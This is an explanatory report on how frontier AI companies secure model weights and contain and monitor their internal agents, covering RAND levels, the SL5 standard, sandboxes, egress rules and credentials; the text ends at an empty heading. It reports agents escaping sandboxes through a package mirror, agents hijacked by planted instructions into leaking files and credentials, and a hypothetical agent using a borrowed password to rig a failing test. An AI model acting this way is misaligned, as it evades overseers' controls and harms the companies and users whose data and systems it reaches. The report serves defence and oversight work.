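# Containment and Monitoring Inside Frontier AI Companies: Designs, Evidence and Limits

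## What is being contained and monitored, and against whom?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They have to protect those models from theft. They also have to watch what the models do inside the company, because AI now does much of the firms' own programming and research. Containment means limiting what a model, a program or a person can reach, and what can leave the company's systems. Monitoring means recording and reviewing activity so that staff can notice and stop harmful behaviour.

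A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that is preparing AI companies for SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) explained that a company whose weights are stolen loses more than its investment. The thief can remove the safety training, and the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

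An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. For example, it might read a file, run a program and use the result to choose its next step. It sometimes works this way for hours. The transcript is the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in a session. It usually includes some or all of the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

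### The parts of a development environment

The development environment is the set of clusters, code, data, credentials and test systems in which a company trains, evaluates and uses its models. Layouts differ and companies publish few details, but the main parts are much the same across companies.

Companies train models on clusters, which are thousands of specialised chips in a data centre working on one job for weeks or months. At intervals the training program saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights at that moment, so that a crash does not wipe out the run. A single run can therefore leave many copies in storage. In May 2025 Thiergart noted that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected companies to end.

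Engineers run a model by loading its weights onto inference servers, the machines that receive requests and compute answers. These servers hold a copy of the weights in memory and must accept requests, so they are harder to isolate than storage.

Tests of agents run in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that hold the files and tools for a task and block or filter access to everything else, often including the internet. Few sandboxes are completely cut off, because an agent that builds software usually needs libraries that other people wrote. Companies commonly supply these through a package store, an internal server that provides copies of the libraries. Many sandboxes, clusters and people connect to the package store and to other shared services, such as code repositories, logging systems and password stores, so a flaw in one of these services can open a path between parts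 of the environment that its designers meant to keep separate.

Coding agents also run on employees' own machines, where they often use the employee's logins and can reach much of what the employee can. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, describes how an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text and access to the cluster after a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the faulty debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimated that this would normally have taken two to three days. The company presents the case as a success, which it was, but it also shows that an agent may have access to training systems during ordinary work.

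Egress is data or connections leaving a protected environment, and how well a limit on it works depends on what it is supposed to keep in. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second, a thief would need almost two days to copy it out, and somebody may notice in that time. The same cap is useless for protecting a new training method, which, as Thiergart pointed out, may amount to a couple of lines of code.

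### Three threats

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names three ways a model can do harm before its release: theft, misuse by people inside the company, and harmful actions by autonomous systems. Each involves a different adversary.

An outside attacker must first gain access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates models for AI companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for sending requests to publicly available models. Attackers later also probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. One common defence is to make a key work only from the company's own network. This does not stop an employee on that network from misusing the key.

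The insider, by contrast, is someone the company has let in, and may be dishonest or merely careless. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. The engineer was working on those designs, so a stricter login would not have stopped the copying. Requiring a second person to approve any bulk copying is more likely to work, and so is the fear of prosecution. But fear does little to stop careless employees, who do not know that anything is wrong, and it is hard to see how it would deter a model. The approval rule is also weaker if one copy of a model makes the request and another copy with the same faults reviews it.

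The third possibility is that the model itself acts against its developers' intent. METR wrote in July 2026 that "AI agents sometimes take sophisticated actions in violation of human intent." In September, its president gave the US Senate written testimony on one such case, the incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In a much smaller, hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to make a failing test pass. The agent finds a colleague's password in a configuration file, uses it to log in to another system and changes the test. A network restriction and a login check would both let the agent through, because it is already inside the network and the password is valid.

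The company may catch this agent through its transcript. A monitor, an automated system that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, can find the borrowed password in the record of commands, and perhaps the plan to use it in the chain of thought. Human thieves leave no such record of their reasoning. If an outsider copies the weights and runs them on other hardware, the company will never see the transcripts.

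Thiergart argued that companies should treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat, since nobody has experience with insiders that operate so autonomously. The comparison is useful up to a point. Like an employee, an agent has valid access, but a company can record nearly everything an agent does, run it in a sandbox and switch it off, which it cannot do with staff. However, a company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and a fault in the model is then present in every copy.

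The threats also combine. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may carry them out with an employee's access. Attackers may also have aims other than theft. Thiergart warned of sabotage, including covert tampering with training data or the model, which might cause damage gradually and be very hard to detect.

### Prevention, detection and response

Prevention stops a harmful act. It includes access limits, sandbox walls and blocking review, in which a person or program checks an action before it goes ahead and can refuse it. Detection identifies an act while it is under way or afterwards. Much of it is offline monitoring, the review of actions an agent has already carried out. Response comes next, when people halt the agent, cancel its credentials, repair what it changed and work out how the act happened.

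Which of these matters most depends on the harm. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so detection is too late once a full copy is out, and companies have to rely mainly on prevention. Engineers can often reverse bad code that an agent has inserted into an internal tool, provided they hear about it before other systems come to depend on that code.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a rare view of such a system in operation. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 21,000 actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking. The 50 or so with the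 highest priority go to human reviewers.

A mitigation is effective if it lowers the probability or size of a harm by a demonstrable amount. Counts of blocked actions cannot establish this on their own, because a low rate could mean either that the agents are well behaved or that the filter misses most of what it should stop. To tell which, a tester has to know how many harmful actions went in. One way is to feed the monitor synthetic attacks, which are constructed transcripts of harmful behaviour, and count how many it catches.

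An example with invented numbers shows how useful such a test is. Suppose a company's agents would attempt ten seriously harmful actions in a year, blocking review stops 80% of them, and offline monitoring catches half of the rest in time to undo the damage. The expected number that gets through is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. This calculation is correct only if the 50% is the catch rate on actions that blocking review has missed. If both layers use similar models with similar blind spots, offline monitoring may catch none of those actions, and two would get through, even if it scored well when tested alone.

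A measure can also limit the size of the harm. An agent that can reach one test server will do less damage than an agent with access to the cluster, even if both misbehave equally often. Delay also has some value. Thiergart does not believe any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she still wants strong containment because it would give people time to find something better.

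### Why the risk begins before release

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models for its own work. Frontier companies first deploy their most advanced models internally, testing and revising them for weeks or months before any public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During that time, the weights can be stolen, and agents running on the new model may already have access to company systems. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage the risk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, raises the possibility that companies will withhold more of their best systems from customers to gain an edge over competitors.

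Anthropic has published figures on how much it relies on its own agents. According to the company, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in early 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. On October 26, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude's share was over 90% in September, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

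For the second figure, Montoro observed that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches production without human changes. In June, the company had reported a second-quarter figure of eight times the 2024 level, but that was for code merged by the typical engineer. The two numbers probably measure different things, so comparing them does not show a more than fivefold jump in three months. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

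Anthropic's September measurements covered more than code. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. Using a Claude model to grade Claude's role is weak support for a figure as exact as 26%, though the increase is consistent with the code figures.

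In the one outside check so far, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. OpenAI also runs agents internally and has a system for monitoring them, which METR and Redwood Research staff spent three weeks stress-testing for an October report.

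At these volumes, people cannot read everything that agents produce. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change to its codebase. When the company ran the reviewer over past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. That is a real gain over human review alone, but those bugs were accidental, and code that a model had written to slip past a reviewer could be much harder to catch.

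Anthropic wrote in an amended filing in November that it might imminently meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). It added that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it may recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened.

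## What do the highest security levels require?

### Five attackers and five levels

The security levels SL1 to SL5 come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out what a company would need to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing a model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six security specialists from government. They defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class to a security level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up report about protecting research ideas, uses the same classes.

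| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
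| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fall under SL3 because they already have access, although they have far less money and skill than a syndicate. The top states can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. RAND also claims less for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

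RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting outdated software or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Others need a state's patience or equipment, such as training a spy to become a strong job candidate, or reading data from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. RAND found evidence that the vast majority of the 38 have actually been used.

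Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. Defences against a vector then went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

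The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about state attackers, especially about leaked signals and access to large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. They also disagreed about what it takes to reach SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore presents its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a complete standard.

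### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. These are the main additions at the three highest levels in RAND's benchmarks.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Weights in a few central stores, which staff reach only through restricted interfaces | Weights on physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data | Complete isolation, with at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving by all routes together |
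| Physical access | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Guards and digital systems on every route; no phones or laptops nearby | Several armed guards; nobody works alone; device inspections about once a week |
| Hardware | Separate machines for weights, from reviewed suppliers | Confidential computing; simple special-purpose chips at every outside connection | Formal proof that critical components work as designed; tamperproof enclosures for some devices |
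| Staff | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights | Reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information; bodyguards for key people |
| Supply chain | An inventory of all software; suppliers with access must match the company's own security | Only approved programs run, with evidence of how each was built | Software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source; continuous vetting of hardware makers |
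| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

SL3 largely addresses the threat from insiders. Nobody, not even an authorised researcher, can read the weights file directly. Staff instead use software that answers a narrow set of requests, run their own code on a machine that can send out very little data, or go to a room with an isolated network. RAND suggests limits of 100 people for running their own code, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. These restrictions already affect research, because popular tools for debugging a model and studying its internals need full access to the weights. Some of the experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

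At SL4, the measures RAND describes no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. An attacker who uses a zero-day to take full control of a server can switch off a software limit on outgoing data, but can't make a low-bandwidth cable carry data any faster.

SL5 adds an air gap, so the network holding the weights has no connection to the outside world. This removes the easiest routes for a remote attacker. But data and equipment still have to go in and out, and RAND's list of attack vectors includes digital access to air-gapped networks. As one example of a successful attack on a well-defended target, RAND cites the Stuxnet worm, which entered Iran's nuclear programme through hacked suppliers.

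An air gap also prevents a company from selling access to the model over the internet. To allow such access while protecting the weights, RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without revealing it. The new version would hold the weights themselves, answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and many design questions were open, including how thousands of modules could work together quickly enough.

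Higher security levels require more layers because RAND assumes that a state will get through some of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker can defeat any single layer half the time. If the layers are independent, two would let through 25% of attempts, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. More attempts would succeed if the layers shared a weakness, such as one administrator who controls all eight. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count the failure of any one as a failure of the system.

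### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". In March 2025, the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, began working out what companies would have to do to reach it. Its technical track has about 100 people from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. The acknowledged contributors include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed does not imply that they endorse the standard.

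The standard has 43 controls, or individual requirements, in ten families such as access control, personnel security and supply chain. One control, for example, requires two people to approve any operation on the weights. The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations already use. The task force keeps NIST's text and adds guidance for AI, so a security team can see what is new. About ten controls mostly refer to existing NIST advice on supply chains. The more original material covers networks, AI chips, staff and incoming data.

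A Red Zone is a sealed space built to the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle classified information. It has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding to keep signals from leaking out, no wireless devices, and double doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. All equipment on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network, sits inside Red Zones. The network can join several sites over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

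Within the network, Weight Enclaves hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including those that train and run the model. Only tested and digitally signed code runs there. When a model designs an experiment, the plan leaves the enclave through a deliberately narrow connection, and the experiment runs in a confined environment elsewhere on the SL5 Network. This suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues have that case in mind because they expect that, as companies approach fully automated AI research, more of a model's value will come from internal use than from customers.

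The SL5 standard would change training a great deal, because each enclave has to fit in a single facility and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. The industry is moving the other way. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model across them, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the standard's restrictions may rule out training across sites. They mention one speculative alternative, in which staff carry each day's updates between sites by hand, and ask for better ideas.

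This first version covers only what takes years to arrange. A company cannot quickly add shielding to a finished data centre, and chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory. Recruiting and vetting enough trusted staff is also slow. The aim is for a company to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Later versions are meant to add the more familiar controls, starting from a set the US Defense Department already uses.

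The standard treats a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intent, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for that threat, although it says most defences against states should help. RAND's 2024 benchmarks deal only with the theft of weights. A company that met SL5 in full would therefore still need other ways to control what its agents do with their access.

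### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy them. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while it is in use, including on AI chips.

1. The chip starts up, measures its own firmware (its built-in software) and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer placed in the hardware.
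2. The owner of the weights checks the signature, a step known as attestation, and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.
3. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts anything sensitive again before the server regains access.

An administrator with full control of the server would then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

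Confidential computing still falls short of SL5, according to Thiergart and colleagues. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the memory barrier and the code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, but the standard requires the AI chip to enforce them itself. Commercial designs also exclude physical attacks, so they don't guarantee protection against someone who can open the machine. That is a serious omission for SL5, since a state might bribe a technician or tamper with equipment during delivery.

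Permitted operations that are harmless alone might also leak data when combined in a series. The standard suggests two remedies. A chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or engineers could merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. It is not yet clear whether either would work for frontier training, or whether suitable chips will be on sale in time. Customers have to persuade chip makers to add such features years ahead, and the makers have other buyers to satisfy.

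### Staff vetting

The SL5 standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from staff with ordinary corporate access up to custodians of the weights. All staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the two highest levels, vetting includes interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

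A private company can use only the records it can lawfully obtain, which excludes much of what a government can check. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the best approximation of government clearance feasible for the private sector, but leave open whether it is good enough. Companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government or new laws. Privacy law may also restrict how closely a company can watch its staff. The standard mentions California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, as a difficult case.

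Government clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and the FBI's Robert Hanssen. Recruiters can also lie about whom they work for. An employee with a clean background check from the year before might think AI is advancing too fast, help someone posing as a campaigner, and never learn that a foreign intelligence service was behind the request.

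That is a reason to check people again and to watch for changes. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The SL5 standard looks less strict on repeat checks than RAND's SL3 benchmark. Custodians are screened again every 13 months under the SL5 standard, while anyone with access to weights is screened again every six months under the SL3 benchmark. The SL5 standard's intensive monitoring between checks may make up for this.

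### Screening data from outside

An air-gapped company still needs training data, software and documents from outside, and any of these may carry an attack. Poisoned training examples can plant hidden behaviour in a model, and documents, like web pages, can carry instructions that hijack an agent. Under the standard, all outside data waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People then review what the screening flags, or a sample of it.

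Screening is the weak part. Thiergart and colleagues call the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and say that fixing them will take research breakthroughs, which may not come. Reviewers concentrate on flagged items, so an attack that the screening misses can enter the network without anyone looking at it. Random checks on cleared data would catch a few more attacks, but no team can read an entire training set.

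The air gap would still prevent a hijacked agent inside it from sending weights over the internet, but the agent could sabotage research or weaken the security code it was helping to write.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, are much harder to confine than weights and can be very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival could use it in one model after another.

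Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights, such as drawing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. Even amateurs could exploit some vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees who talk too freely. The ratings came from only 20 experts, half of whom contributed without attending the workshop, so they are weaker evidence than the interviews behind the weight levels.

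The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person and system gets only the knowledge they need. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, divided networks and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might move researchers into isolated facilities and restrict their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than securing model weights does, because nearly everything a researcher does involves ideas.

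Agents make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show an engineer details of a project they don't have permission to see. The company can restrict the assistant's access as it would a person's, but the assistant is useful partly because it can read so much.

### Where companies stand

There is little public evidence about companies' current security levels. In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that organisations, including some outside AI, had already adopted many of the measures, mainly those at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures and could probably start on ISL3 now. RAND supported neither statement with an audit or ratings of individual companies. Some of the experts work for these companies, so they know the systems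 but also have a reason to judge them generously.

Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. SL2 allows weights only on servers, so any company where this happened fell short of SL2 on that point. However, Thiergart named no company, and the remark is a year and a half old. Together, these statements are consistent with companies being around SL2 with some SL3 measures in place, but they are too vague to establish it.

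No SL5 facility is known to exist, so no public test has shown that one works. The case for the design rests on expert judgement and on practices borrowed mainly from intelligence agencies. Several US agencies are on RAND's own list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Companies also have no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data-centre security, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Their draft, SP 800-239, was open for public comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026, and is meant to lay the groundwork for such guidelines. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, and compares the threats with those facing scientific supercomputers. Its recommendations include confidential computing, continuous checks on every user and device, extensive logging, and human approval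 for critical steps such as putting a model into production. The draft also counts autonomous agents as insiders.

NIST's draft gives basic recommendations without graded levels, so a company could follow them all and still not know which attackers it could stop. The draft covers only the computing environment, and NIST has left buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to separate work. Those areas include much of what the SL5 standard requires companies to start on first.

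### Research speed and the case for starting early

SL5 would slow researchers down in many small ways. They could not open an interactive session next to the weights to try out a line of code, because every program there must first be tested and signed. Popular machine-learning software depends on so many other packages that it would probably fail the review RAND requires even at SL4, so a company would have to secure it at great effort or write its own. RAND's SL4 benchmark also requires a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to object.

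Repairs would also take longer. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Under the SL5 standard, a custodian must accompany a visiting technician throughout the visit. RAND would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. The security team would have to grow. At SL3 it needs about two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more, and at SL4 it needs about 100.

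The SL5 standard does not estimate the total expense or the total research time that would be lost. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to hurt productivity and collaboration. A company might reasonably fear that less careful competitors will overtake it if it alone accepts the restrictions.

Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid that dilemma by separating preparation from use. A company can construct a suitable building, press chip makers for security features and begin vetting staff while its researchers work as before. It accepts the restrictions only if it later decides it needs SL5. A company that hasn't prepared won't have that option, because nobody can add hardware isolation to a chip after manufacture. RAND similarly advised companies that may have to climb several levels within a few years to start early on the measures with long lead times.

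This argument is convincing for buildings and chips, where preparing early mostly costs money, but weaker for working habits. Researchers whose tools rely on an internet connection, and whose training runs span several sites, would probably struggle to change over in six months even if the building were ready. To find out whether they could, a company would have to run some real projects under SL5 rules in advance, which would slow those projects down. Preparation also cannot guarantee what depends on others, such as better detection of malicious data or government help with vetting.

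The timetable may be too slow as well. The standard is meant mainly for companies approaching fully automated AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. Amodei's range ends in early 2028, just as the standard's target period of 2028 to 2029 begins. If he is right, a company could have a model that needs SL5 before it has a facility secure enough to hold it. The company would then have to rely on SL3 and SL4 measures, many of which don't require new buildings or chips.

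## How is an AI agent kept inside its environment?

An AI model can only write commands as text. An ordinary program, often called a harness, runs them on a computer and returns the results. The model's weights are usually kept on separate inference servers, so a company must defend two boundaries, one around the computer where the agent's commands run and one around the servers that hold the weights. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has not yet reached the weights, though it may be closer to them.

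According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), each part of an agent system should see only some of the files, have limited network access and hold no credentials unless someone has explicitly granted them. These limits work only if every route by which the agent can affect something passes through a check. A single tool that runs outside the sandbox can let the agent bypass the restrictions inside it.

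### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, which keeps an agent from reading or deleting files outside its container by normal means. All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests known as system calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing containers, warns that one exploitable flaw in the kernel is enough for an agent to escape.

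One way to strengthen a container is to run it with gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the real kernel and handles the container's system calls itself. This leaves the agent much less of the kernel to attack, but programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly because it has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To get out, it must exploit another flaw, either in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in something connected to it. Starting a full virtual machine for every task can be slow, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses a stripped-down kind called Firecracker, which starts in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give each job its own machine.

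The right form of containment depends partly on who is watching the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three arrangements. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on a server, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer in a lighter sandbox, where it can read files but write only in the project folder, and has no network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine with access only to the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic reasoned that programmers can usually judge whether a command is safe, while most office workers cannot.

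Strong isolation can also prevent security teams from monitoring an agent. Corporate customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that the logs do not replace live monitoring.

It also matters where the rules are enforced, because an agent that takes over its virtual machine can switch off network-blocking software running there. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the network, file and credential rules in a separate virtual machine that handles all the agent's contact with the outside. This worsened file performance and the delay on small messages by less than 15%. Network bandwidth fell by half or more, but the researchers found that this had little effect on typical agent tasks.

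These measures don't contain an agent that runs without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents do not use one, though it describes the evidence as anecdotal. Anthropic disclosed in a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that only some of its own autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes. By August, it said the most autonomous forms of internal use had either a sandbox or a classifier that screens actions. A classifier is not equivalent to a sandbox because it can miss harmful actions.

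### Outbound network rules

The usual starting point is to block every outbound connection except those to an allowlist, a list of the few destinations the agent needs. This prevents the agent from downloading tools from an arbitrary website or sending files there. An allowlist is adequate only if everything the agent can do at an approved address is acceptable.

Anthropic found that this assumption was wrong for Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the allowlist. An outside researcher reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox and the allowlist both worked as designed. Anthropic added a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. The company now thinks of an approved address as permission to use every function available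 there.

The new check runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other requests. The check is therefore on the agent's side of the boundary, which is the arrangement *Airlock* is meant to avoid.

Anthropic applies the same approach to whole computing clusters, which now block all outbound traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After a misconfigured test environment let models onto the internet, the company also set rules for outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities. Under these rules, a test sandbox should normally connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside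 a second sandbox.

### Package mirrors and web caches

A package mirror stores a copy of a public collection of software libraries, so the sandbox never has to contact the public one. A web cache similarly fetches web pages for the agent, under rules that the company sets centrally.

OpenAI has described how its research environment used both before July 2026. Each training or evaluation run had its own containers, and separate controls governed their network access. The containers got packages from internal mirrors, and some runs could also use a web cache. Others were meant to have no internet access or tools. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled connections and trace network activity to a particular model.

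The design depends on the package mirror being secure. A mirror that fetches new packages on request takes instructions from agents and is connected to the internet, and in July OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in this service to get online. A company could instead fill the mirror with a fixed set of packages and disconnect it. This removes that route to the internet, but an agent that needs a missing package has to wait for somebody to add it.

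Mirrors and caches can also pass on unsafe content, such as a tampered library or a web page with planted instructions.

### Credentials

Network rules decide which systems an agent can contact, and its credentials decide what it can do there. The safest place for a credential is outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* does this in three steps:

1. The virtual machine holds a meaningless placeholder instead of the real password or key.
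2. When the agent sends a request to an approved service, a program outside the virtual machine replaces the placeholder with the real credential.
3. The same program removes the credential from any reply before the agent sees it.

The agent can then use the credential but cannot copy it. It can still misuse the access the credential gives, so the permissions have to be narrow as well. An agent that only needs to read a database should have a credential that cannot delete anything from it. In Cowork, the user's own login stays outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a token for that session with fewer permissions. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's login.

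Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. At Anthropic, the most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. But an agent can issue many commands in an hour, so limiting what its credentials allow it to do probably matters more than making them expire quickly.

An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed why the model's own judgement is a poor last defence. A tester tricked an employee into giving Claude a task that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request did not look like an attack because it came from an authorised user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

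### Two-person approval

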